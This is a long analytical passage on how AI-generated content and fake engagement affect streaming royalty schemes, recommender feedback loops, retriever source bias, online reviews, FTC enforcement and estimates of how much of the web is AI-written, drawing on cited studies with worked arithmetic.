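Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, of which $7 goes to royalties. If each bot account streams as much as Smith's did, a fraudster needs about 262 accounts to make 5 million plays a month, which cost $2,620. Under the pro rata rule, the accounts bring in $19,608, ignoring the small amount their subscriptions add to the pool. Under the user-centric rule, they bring in at most the $7 each account contributed, or $1,834 in total. The fraudster then loses money even if the service detects none of the fraud, and generating more songs doesn't help.

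This protection fails if someone else pays for the account. A fraudster who breaks into a subscriber's account can take part of that person's $7. If the subscriber plays 90 songs in a month and the fraudster adds 10 fake plays, the fake plays earn 70 cents, or 7 cents each. Under the pro rata rule they would earn only 0.4 cents each. Stolen accounts of people who listen to little music would therefore become especially valuable, and a few extra plays on each would be hard to spot. Free, ad-funded accounts pose a similar problem because they cost the fraudster nothing.

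The rule also does not necessarily discourage the very short noise recordings that some uploaders have used to multiply paid plays. If a subscriber plays 100 songs during the day and 900 noise tracks while asleep, the noise uploader gets 90% of the subscriber's $7, or $6.30. Under the pro rata rule, the uploader would get $3.60 for the same plays.

User-centric payment also moves money between genuine artists. Suppose a service has two subscribers who each contribute $7 a month. One plays a band 900 times that month, and the other plays a jazz singer 100 times. Under the pro rata rule, the band gets $12.60 and the singer gets $1.40. Under the user-centric rule, they get $7 each. Artists whose fans listen a lot would lose income to artists whose fans listen only occasionally, even on a service with no fraud.

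## Recommendation signals

Changing how a streaming service divides royalties doesn't change which songs it recommends, and recommendations influence what people play. Video apps, social feeds and shops face the same problem. They learn what to recommend from people's past responses, so a flood of synthetic content can affect what they learn as well as how they divide attention.

### How a feed learns

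When someone opens a video app, the feed first narrows millions of videos to perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as new uploads from channels the person follows and videos that similar viewers watched. A model then predicts how the person would respond to each one. Suppose it predicts a 40% chance that the person will finish a video and a 1% chance that they will share it, and the platform values a share as much as ten finished videos. The video's score is then 0.4 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.5.

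The feed shows the candidates with the highest scores and logs what the person does with them. Developers later retrain the model on these logs, which changes its next predictions.

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that only recommended items receive feedback. If the model wrongly gives a video a low score, few people see it, so the logs contain little feedback that could correct the mistake.

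The loop can also concentrate demand. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop that regularly retrained its recommender on customers' purchases, starting from real Amazon purchase histories. Individual customers bought a wider range of items, but with most recommenders tested, total sales became more concentrated on a few popular ones. An item that gains an early lead through luck or fraud may therefore keep it.

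### Competition for trial showings

A new video has no logged responses, so the platform has to show it to some people to find out how well it does. Suppose a platform sets aside 10 million of these trial showings a day and divides them equally among new videos. At 100,000 uploads a day, each video gets 100 showings. If a flood of synthetic videos doubles uploads to 200,000, each gets 50.

The share of people who click during the trial is only an estimate of the video's true click rate, p. With n showings, the typical size of the error due to chance is

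standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a video with a true click rate of 5%, the standard error of the measured rate rises from about 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points when showings fall from 100 to 50.

If the platform promotes every video that at least 10% of trial viewers click, a video with a true click rate of 5% has a 2.8% chance of passing by luck with 100 showings and a 10.4% chance with 50. If all uploads were this mediocre, the platform would promote about 2,800 of them a day before the flood and 20,700 after it. The flood has less effect on a good video's chance of passing in this example. A video with a true click rate of 12% would fail the trial 27% of the time instead of 23%, but if it passed, it would compete with many more mediocre videos that had passed by luck.

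Real feeds can divide trials unequally, either by no longer showing a video that does badly early on or by giving more showings to people whose earlier videos did well. The second method protects viewers from some of the flood but makes it harder for newcomers to be noticed.

### Testing variants against the metric

People who can generate videos cheaply can also take advantage of luck. In the example above, someone who uploads 1,000 mediocre videos can expect about 104 to pass a 50-showing trial.

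Producers of synthetic content can also search for whatever gets the most clicks. Suppose someone makes many versions of one video that differ only in their title and opening image, and the versions' true click rates follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 1,000 versions will have a click rate of about 8.2%. Showing each version 50 times is not enough to find it, because at that number chance differences in click rate are larger than the real ones. However, the platform provides the test audience free of charge.

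The headline and cover image that get the most clicks don't make the video any better. People tested both against click rates long before generative models, but making 1,000 versions used to take a lot of work.

### Fake responses in the logs

Fake plays take money from a royalty pool in the month they occur. They can affect a recommender for longer, because retraining uses them as evidence of what people like.

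*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated how this can spread to genuine users. The main experiments had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, and a group of coordinated accounts tried to promote 40 of the items. In each of 30 rounds, these accounts interacted with the 40 items, the recommender took account of those interactions, and every ordinary user received ten recommendations and responded to some of them. Li and colleagues then compared the 40 items' share of ordinary users' recommendations with their share in a matching run without the fake activity.

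They repeated this with public data on news, films and music, and with different ranking methods. The table gives the increase in the promoted items' share of recommendations, in percentage points.

| Data | Random ranking | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, personal interests and other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

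The coordinated accounts made only 1,120 fake interactions in each run. Ordinary users received at most 60,000 recommendations in total, so in the music experiment the fake interactions may have produced as many as 28,000 extra recommendations.

Some recommenders were harder to manipulate, including LightGCN, which learns from the network of connections between users and items. Fake profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect on LightGCN's recommendations. Profiles that also interacted with popular films, and so resembled genuine users, had almost no effect until Li and colleagues raised the rate of fake profiles above 15%. At 25%, these profiles increased the film's share of recommendations by about 3.5 percentage points.

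A separate test on a smaller film dataset found that a promoted film could rise more than 1,250 places without reaching any user's top 20. Studies that measure only how far fake accounts raise an item's rank can therefore overstate how much viewers notice.

A simulation like this can show cause and effect within its own rules, because each pair of runs differs only in the fake activity and what follows from it, but it can't measure how common such manipulation is on YouTube or TikTok. The simulated users in the main experiments behaved according to invented rules, and when Li and colleagues spread the same number of fake interactions over more users in the music experiment, the effect shrank. They also tested coordinated accounts rather than AI content, so the results apply equally to bots that promote human work.

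Researchers rely on simulations largely because they have little access to the real systems. Barlacchi and colleagues mention platform restrictions and short observation periods as obstacles to experiments on real users.

### Source bias

AI text can gain an advantage in rankings even if nobody fakes engagement with it. Many search engines and recommenders use neural retrievers, models that turn a query and each document into lists of numbers and rank the documents by how well the numbers match. Some of these models tend to rank AI text above human text with the same meaning, which is called source bias.

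Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and searched the mixture. In a sample of 50 pairs from each collection, raters almost always judged the two versions equally relevant, although the raters were the researchers and their colleagues.

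One retriever, ANCE, put a correct AI rewrite first in 24.7% of searches of the abstracts and a correct human original first in 15.3%. Dai and colleagues expressed such gaps as

relative Δ = (human − AI) / (½ × (human + AI)) × 100%

which gives −47% here. Across four neural retrievers and both collections, the figure for first place ranged from −7% to −52%. For the top five places, which give lower positions less weight, the range was only −2% to −21%. The bias therefore matters most where people see one item at a time, and less where they look through a list.

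Older methods that match words rather than meanings ranked the human originals higher, except that one of them, BM25, showed no preference for the top rank when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites.

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers match AI text more easily because the retrievers resemble the models that wrote it. They also found that AI text had lower perplexity, which means a language model can predict its words more easily. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that low perplexity causes retrievers to overrate text.

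Two studies from 2026 confirmed the bias but traced it to how developers train retrievers. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and passages that people marked as relevant. Before training, the retriever Contriever favoured human abstracts over AI rewrites, with a relative Δ of +20% for first place. Afterwards it favoured the rewrites, at −26%.

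Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently pushes retrievers towards AI text, but their figures are more mixed. After this training, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and collection favoured AI text in first place, but in three of the eight the preference for AI text had been stronger before. The choice of training text had a clearer effect on Contriever, which had a relative Δ of +96% after training on human Wikipedia passages and −50% after training on AI rewrites of the same passages. The bias could therefore grow if developers train retrievers on web text that is increasingly AI-generated.

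Their results also count against the perplexity explanation. If predictability raised relevance scores, the more predictable version of a passage should usually have scored higher. It did so only about half the time, and in one test 42% of the time.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels gave AI text more of the top five places than human text on every dataset, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results.

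The labels may explain this. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same way, so a retriever that has learned to favor this style in relevant passages will also favor it in AI text. Predictability alone explains very little, since its correlation with relevance scores was no stronger than −0.033. Other features of style probably matter more.

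Not every model that judges relevance favors AI-written text. In the 2025 study *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a language model did not grade AI rewrites of human documents higher than the originals.

In *Source Echo Chamber*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) extended the research to recommendations. They had language models rewrite Amazon product descriptions and tested recommenders that predict which product a person will review next. Most ranked the rewritten descriptions above the originals, although human raters showed no such preference. Zhou and colleagues then simulated repeated rounds of clicks and retraining, and the advantage of AI descriptions grew until it levelled off. It grew even in some cases where the recommender had initially ranked the human descriptions higher.

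The size of that growth depends on strong assumptions. The recommender generated the simulated clicks, and in the main version users looked only at the top-ranked item. Each round therefore trained the recommender largely on its own previous choices. Other models of clicking gave similar results, but real shoppers' clicks would also reflect preferences that the simulation left out.

Most of these experiments also compare an AI text with the human text it was based on. A typical item in a content flood has no human original, and may be much worse than the human items it competes with. The studies give sellers a reason to have a chatbot rewrite their product descriptions, but don't establish that recommenders favour bad AI content over good human content.

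### What new accounts see

For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos, in its feed. It judged 104 of them, or 21%, to be "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI content. Search Engine Journal reports that Kapwing did the same on TikTok and counted 294 out of 500, or 59%.

These figures are less precise than they look, because each comes from a single account. Feeds respond to what people watch, so 500 videos on one account are not 500 independent samples. The Decoder reports that the first 16 Shorts contained no AI videos and that the share then climbed. A reviewer who pauses to decide whether a video is AI-generated may cause the feed to show more like it. Differences between the two accounts could partly explain the gap between YouTube and TikTok.

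The label also depends on reviewers' judgement. Kapwing applied it on TikTok to videos with obvious AI visuals and to low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. Reviewers could have missed convincing AI videos, and people may disagree about which videos are low-quality. Kapwing sells video tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The share of slop varies widely by topic. Kapwing checked 10,742 videos featured under popular TikTok tags and classed 57% of those in the children's category as slop, compared with 35% in science and education and 1.3% in fashion. AI videos seem to be most common where pictures and a voiceover are enough, and rare where viewers expect to see a real person demonstrate something.

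None of this shows whether the feeds favour AI videos. If 21% of new Shorts were AI slop, a feed that picked new Shorts at random would show the same share. To find out, researchers would need to compare what people upload with what feeds show, using many accounts that behave in different ways. Deezer's figures for uploads and plays can't answer the question, because the company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations.

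Kapwing also examined the top 100 channels in each country, about 15,000 in all. It classed 278 of them, or just under 2%, as AI slop. Those 278 channels together had over 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year, according to the Daily Dot. That averages about $420,000 per channel, but the ten highest earners accounted for $33.6 million of the total.

The earnings are estimates from Social Blade, a website that tracks channel statistics. They cover only successful channels, so they don't indicate what a typical maker of AI videos earns. The journalist Max Read, whom The Decoder cites, says most makers come from middle-income countries where YouTube can pay more than the median wage.

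### When the engagement is real

Some people may watch AI videos or play AI songs because they enjoy them. In that case the engagement data are accurate, and critics are really objecting to what the platform has chosen to optimise.

Many new Deezer subscribers already had AI tracks in their playlists, which offers some support for this. According to Wendel, about 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 had at least one such track. People usually keep songs they like, although they may also save a playlist that somebody else made.

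However, one track is a low threshold. If one in every 200 saved tracks were AI-generated and these tracks were spread at random, a person with 170 saved tracks would have a 57% chance of having at least one. The finding is therefore compatible with AI music making up only a tiny share of saved tracks.

In Deezer's survey with the polling company Ipsos, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, but 41% wanted to filter it out and 72% wanted to know when their service recommends it. Someone who plays an AI song without knowing its origin may like how it sounds and still not want to hear it once they know. The play is accurate evidence of whether they like the sound, but not of whether they want to hear the song knowing that AI made it.

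The objection is strongest when people knowingly choose AI content and come back for more. It doesn't apply to fake responses or to videos that pass a short trial by luck. It also doesn't explain source bias, since human raters saw little or no difference between the texts that the models ranked differently.

Even then, finishing a video is only a proxy for valuing it. A small child may watch an AI-generated cartoon to the end and then ten more, while the parents would prefer that the feed showed something else. Better fraud detection would not resolve this conflict, because the platform has recorded the child's response correctly.

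## Reviews and ratings

Shoppers also learn from other people's responses, but they read many of those responses themselves instead of leaving it all to a model.

### What a review tells a buyer

Suppose everyone who buys a blender reviews it. Of the people who buy a good blender, 80% post praise, and so do 40% of those who buy a bad one. The rest complain. A shopper who reads a positive review can update her opinion with

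odds after = odds before × P(praise | good) / P(praise | bad)

The fraction at the end is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the review doubles the odds that the blender is good. If she started at even odds, she should now think the chance is 67%.

Now suppose that 30% of all reviews are praise that somebody posted regardless of quality. The ratio becomes

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.86 / 0.58 ≈ 1.5

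and the same review only takes her to 60%. Five independent positive reviews would have made her 97% sure before, but now justify only 88%. She would need about nine to be as sure as five used to make her. If she doesn't know about the fakes, she will still be 97% sure, and will buy bad blenders more often than she expects.

In this example, complaints become rarer but stay just as informative, because a bad blender still gets three times as many as a good one. If the 30% were attacks by competitors instead, praise would keep its ratio of 2, but a complaint would reduce the odds that the blender is good only to 61% of their previous value, rather than to a third.

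Sellers of bad products may have more reason to buy praise. If two thirds of the bad blender's reviews were fake praise and none of the good one's were, 80% of each blender's reviews would be positive, and positive reviews would not help the shopper tell the two apart.

### Honest reviews written with AI

People use AI to write reviews in three different situations. A hotel guest may ask a chatbot to tidy up her notes, a booking site may draft a review from her star ratings for her to post, or someone who never stayed there may have a chatbot invent a visit. Only the third kind of review is fake. The other two start from a real guest's judgement, but the AI may replace the details she noticed with phrases that would suit any hotel.

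A review that a site drafts for a guest can also include invented details. If the site has only her ratings of five stars for service and four for cleanliness, it can't write 200 words about her stay without padding or making something up.

Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, measured how much honest reviews lose in this way. They used 56,593 TripAdvisor reviews of 1,969 hotels, all from between 2002 and 2012, so people certainly wrote them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then produced two new versions of each review. It made the edited version by improving the guest's text, with the guest's ratings also provided. It made the drafted version from only the ratings and facts about the hotel and the stay, such as the hotel's name, location and class.

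The AI versions were longer and more alike than the human reviews. Human reviews averaged 188 words, AI-edited ones 265 and AI-drafted ones 201. The average similarity between pairs of reviews, where 1 means identical, was 0.47 for human reviews, 0.51 for edited ones and 0.57 for drafted ones. The human reviews contained about 193,000 different words, the edited ones 103,000 and the drafted ones 18,000, although some of the human total is probably misspellings. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, a program that labels each text's dominant emotion detected 22 emotions in the human versions, 14 in the edited ones and 9 in the drafted ones, mostly admiration.

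Ziv and colleagues then tested how well a recommender could learn from each version. Their basic model knew only which user and which hotel it was dealing with. The others also received the latest reviews by that user and of that hotel, converted to lists of numbers. Each model predicted the star rating that the user would give next, and its typical error was

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

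The models also ranked 100 hotels, one that the user had given five stars and 99 random ones. A model scored 1 for ranking the user's hotel first, 1/2 for second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and 0 for anything lower. The table gives the average score.

| Reviews used in training | Reviews used for predictions | RMSE, in stars | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.154 | 0.061 |
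| Human | Human | 1.014 | 0.078 |
| Edited by AI | Edited by AI | 1.029 | 0.067 |
| Drafted by AI | Drafted by AI | 1.052 | 0.063 |
| Human | Drafted by AI | 1.011 | 0.077 |
| Drafted by AI | Human | 1.041 | 0.062 |

Human reviews worked best, but AI-edited reviews kept 89% of the improvement in RMSE and AI-drafted reviews kept 73%. The AI versions were much less useful for ranking, and their small gains over the basic model could be due to chance.

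Ziv and colleagues conclude that a platform short of reviews could generate some to train its recommender. But the comparison with the basic model probably overstates the benefit of the generated text, because the drafted reviews were based partly on each guest's ratings for things like service and cleanliness, which the basic model was not given. A platform that has those ratings could give them to the recommender as numbers and might do just as well without any text.

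The fifth row of the table is harder to explain. The model trained on human reviews was just as accurate when given only AI drafts, even though any finer preferences had disappeared from them. Ziv and colleagues think human reviews help because they capture those preferences, but human text may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied, which can stop a model from relying too heavily on particular phrases.

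Tone also affected the predictions. When GPT-4o-mini was told to write enthusiastic, balanced or critical drafts, all three sets gave better predictions than the neutral drafts, with RMSEs of 1.030 to 1.038, even though the underlying ratings were the same. Text that helps a recommender doesn't necessarily inform readers, since a set of reviews that dwells on the faults of every hotel would mislead a traveller.

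The experiment tested one kind of recommender and one fairly weak language model, and it replaced all the reviews at once. It also included no reviews of invented stays. In such reviews the rating is false as well as the text, so the harm to a recommender could be much greater.

### Telling AI reviews from human ones

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 300 British adults reviews from a set of 50 about home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and half came from OpenAI's o1 model, which had instructions to sound casual and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants judged 50.8% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to believe fake negative ones.

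Language models did no better at identifying fake reviews, and some did worse. They tended to classify reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

The study used only 25 AI reviews, all from one model, so it can't establish a general error rate. Other research suggests that people's ability to recognise AI content varies a great deal. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of this ability, covering various kinds of content. In 17 of them, the researchers weren't confident that people did better than chance, and accuracy ranged from 28% to 67%. In six others, the researchers were confident that people did better than chance, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 100%. Experience may explain part of the difference. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day recognised AI-written non-fiction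 with high accuracy, while training other readers to spot AI text raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

Purpose-built detectors may do better than people. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salminen and colleagues in which a model trained for the task recognised AI reviews well although people struggled, and later work suggesting that such detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar generator. Reviews are also hard to classify because detectors generally do better on longer texts, and the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged only 30 words.

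### How common AI reviews are

Some of the most striking figures come from companies that sell AI detectors. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) repeats a claim by one of them, Originality.ai, that AI-generated Google reviews increased by 3,333% between 2019 and 2025. It also shows a projection that up to 30% of Google reviews would be AI-generated in 2025. The percentage increase is so large mostly because the starting figure was tiny. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2019, so people probably wrote many of the reviews that the detector flagged for that year.

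Estimates of fake reviews are more reliable, but they don't separate AI from human writing. A 2023 British government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, and that most of these were positive. The review site Trustpilot flags about 6% of the reviews it receives as fake. That share has been fairly stable from year to year, which could mean that AI has added few fakes or that Trustpilot catches a smaller share of them.

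Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for AI's influence without trying to classify any single review. They used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. About 60% were verified, meaning that Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman and colleagues assumed that people who invent reviews mostly post unverified ones. If AI helps them, unverified reviews should change when OpenAI releases a new model or cuts its prices, while verified reviews should not. For the weeks before and after ten such dates, they estimated

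effect = (change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than among verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points more. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The effect was strongest three to five days after the event and came mainly from new models. Price cuts made little difference overall, which makes sense because the price was already negligible. At OpenAI's March 2023 rates, a dollar would have paid for several thousand average-length reviews.

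Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses are using AI to attack competitors more than to praise themselves. But they saw only the reviews that Trustpilot had left up. If a new model led to more fake praise and more fake complaints, and Trustpilot removed most of the fake praise, the data would look the same.

The link to AI is indirect. If AI had written many more of the unverified reviews, they should have become more alike, as the hotel reviews did, but Lerman and colleagues found no significant change in their similarity. The total number of reviews didn't change significantly either, though days on which one company received 20 to 99 unverified reviews became more common after new models came out. The study is reasonable evidence that new models affect reviews on Trustpilot, but it can't establish what share AI wrote. Estimates for shops, travel sites and app stores have the same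 problem, because nobody can reliably tell whether an individual review was written by AI.

### The US rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. Businesses may not write, buy or spread reviews by people who never used the product, or reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. They also may not offer rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative. The rule also covers undisclosed reviews by company insiders and the suppression of negative reviews. Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. The bans depend on whether the experience was real and the review honestly obtained, so a customer who has a chatbot polish a truthful review doesn't appear to break them.

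Enforcement began slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name, giving them five days to explain how they would comply. Before then, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That case, against a company called Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims.

On the same day, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The order had banned the company from offering any AI service that generates reviews, after the FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had used Rytr to produce tens of thousands of them. The FTC decided that the facts it had alleged didn't show that Rytr had broken the law, and that the order unduly burdened innovation. It has since concentrated on businesses that use deceptive reviews rather than on the tools that can write them.

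In April 2026 the FTC announced a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The agency alleged that, until at least November 2024, TruHeight's website carried several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written. The company also gave customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews and used bots to post comments on its social media pages. Truth in Advertising's *There Should Be a Price to Pay for Knowingly Lying to Consumers* states that AI chatbots generated some of the reviews, but in its announcement the FTC mentions software only in connection with the comments.

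The final order required TruHeight and its owners to pay $750,000. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, that is at most $250 each, since some of the money may have been for the false health claims. This is far below the maximum penalty, although the rule was in force for only a few weeks while the reviews were online.

In May 2026 the US Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service under the Consumer Reviews Rule and other laws. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the company as a supposed home repair business that employed no technicians and created fake local listings.

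In the largest settlement, the fashion retailer Shein agreed on 24 November 2026 to pay $100 million. The FTC had accused it of misleading customers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability, but it is no longer allowed to suppress negative reviews.

### Purchase verification

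Neither readers nor language models can reliably spot an invented review from its text, so Meng and colleagues argue that platforms need trustworthy proof of purchase. A shop can accept reviews only from accounts that bought the product, or label reviews from those accounts as verified.

Requiring a verified purchase makes each fake review more expensive. Suppose a marketplace takes a 15% commission, and a seller reimburses accomplices who buy its $20 blender and praise it. Each review costs the seller $3 in commission plus any postage, compared with a small fraction of a cent for the text alone. A competitor who wants to post a verified complaint about the blender has to pay the full $20, most of which goes to the seller under attack.

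But a purchase record can't show why someone wrote a review. Customers who accepted TruHeight's free products in return for five-star reviews could have passed a purchase check, and so could the accomplices with the blenders, whose orders are real.

A purchase doesn't prove that the customer has used the product. The FTC charged the review platform Sitejabber with misrepresenting ratings as coming from customers who had received their orders. The settlement, described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews*, bars Sitejabber from making that claim falsely.

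Sellers can also misuse honest reviews by verified buyers. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against The Bountiful Company for allegedly attaching reviews of one product to another, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *FTC warns about ‘fake reviews’ in letters that could portend enforcement push* (2026). A shop that hides complaints can also mislead buyers, even if every review it leaves up is genuine.

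Verified reviews may also come from an unrepresentative group of customers. Lerman and colleagues found that unverified reviews of the same companies averaged about one star lower, even before OpenAI's releases. Fake complaints could explain some of the gap, but businesses may also invite mainly satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, and unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous. If Trustpilot dropped all unverified reviews, it would lose 40% of its reviews, including many genuine complaints.

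Platforms can also look for suspicious timing, such as a sudden burst of reviews for one company. They need to be careful here too, because on days when a company received 20 to 99 reviews of one kind, about three quarters of them were verified. Many of these bursts may have come from businesses emailing all their recent customers at once.

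## How much of the web is AI-generated

Researchers can estimate the share of AI-written text more reliably for web pages than for reviews, because most pages are long enough for detectors and public archives keep dated copies of them. Even so, four studies from 2026 give different figures (10%, 24%, 35% and about 50%), mainly because they count different things.

### Four measurements

Three of the studies use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers rely on for much of their training text. It adds a new snapshot of the web roughly once a month.

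*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5,118,347 pages in all languages from 71 snapshots of a web archive, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. It counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which were about 58% of the pages in the archive.

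For their Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 web snapshots. Their detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026 and 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that another public archive, the Internet Archive, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took at most one page per website and ran a detector on each page's longest paragraph. By mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of the new pages.

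In May 2026, the marketing agency Graphite published *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covers 55,400 English articles and no other web content. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and has stayed at about half since early 2025.

| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
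| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | Any AI writing or editing | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among them | Any AI writing or editing | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Detector score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Detector score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 35% |
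| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per website, mid-2025 | Any AI writing or assistance | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 50% |

The 24% and 10% figures cover all pages online at one time, including many from before ChatGPT, while Graphite and Dolezal et al. measured only newly added pages. A share of all pages changes more slowly, because old pages stay online.

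How studies separate AI-written from AI-edited text explains less of the difference between their estimates. Graphite has the strictest definition and still reports the highest share. Its detectors also found few mixed articles, with GPTZero labelling only 6.4% as mixed. But detectors disagree widely about mixed text. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, and one flagged 94% while the other flagged 34%.

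The choice of pages matters more. Many companies publish articles mainly to attract visitors from search engines, which gives them a strong reason to use cheap AI text. By contrast, Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in only about 9%. Dolezal and colleagues' rule of one page per website also lowers the weight of sites that publish in bulk, since a site with 10,000 AI articles counts the same as a site with a single page. They also treated a page as new when the archive first saved it, so some of their new pages may be older.

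The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers all pages published since late 2022 that were still online in July 2026. Only 10 to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a machine-readable date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

All four studies also use detectors from one company, Pangram, though Graphite averages Pangram's results with those of two competitors. If Pangram's detectors all miss some kind of AI-generated text, the studies probably miss it too.

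### Correcting for detector errors

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote, because the detector misses some AI pages and wrongly flags some human ones:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.60 (it flags 60% of AI-written pages) and a specificity of 0.99 (it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages). The true share of AI-written pages is then (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote about 153. The detector flags 92 of those and wrongly flags 8 of the 847 human-written pages, for a total of 100.

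A small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.99, the same 10% would imply a true share of only 9%. The correction matters much less for Graphite, whose detectors missed less than 2% of its test articles on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. However, Graphite generated those test articles itself and did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

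To measure specificity, researchers need pages that they know people wrote. Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots in their sample that date from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, and treated nearly every flag in them as a mistake. These snapshots serve as a control because they contain the same kinds of pages as the newer ones, including pages with product lists and repeated phrases.

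The control made a large difference. The main detector, a free model called Open Pangram, had been set to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. On the old snapshots, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. To check that these were mistakes, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and Open Pangram had flagged neither of them.

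Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues instead used test collections, in which much of the AI text came from 2023 models. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI text in a large English collection but only 36% in other languages. The estimate for pages without any English is therefore the least certain. It is 17.0% in the main analysis but ranges from 13% to 18% under other reasonable assumptions.

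Old snapshots also can't show how a detector behaves on newer pages. People may have picked up phrases from chatbots, which would cause more false flags, and newer models may be harder to detect. The main analysis allows the detectors' error rates to change once, after 2021. Variations on that analysis put the AI-generated share in August 2026 between 22.3% and 24.2%.

But when Visokay and colleagues let the error rates change gradually in a smaller trial, the estimated share ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. This version fitted the trial data about equally well. The data alone can't show whether a rise in flags comes from more AI text or more false flags. The stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% for the main estimate therefore understates the uncertainty.

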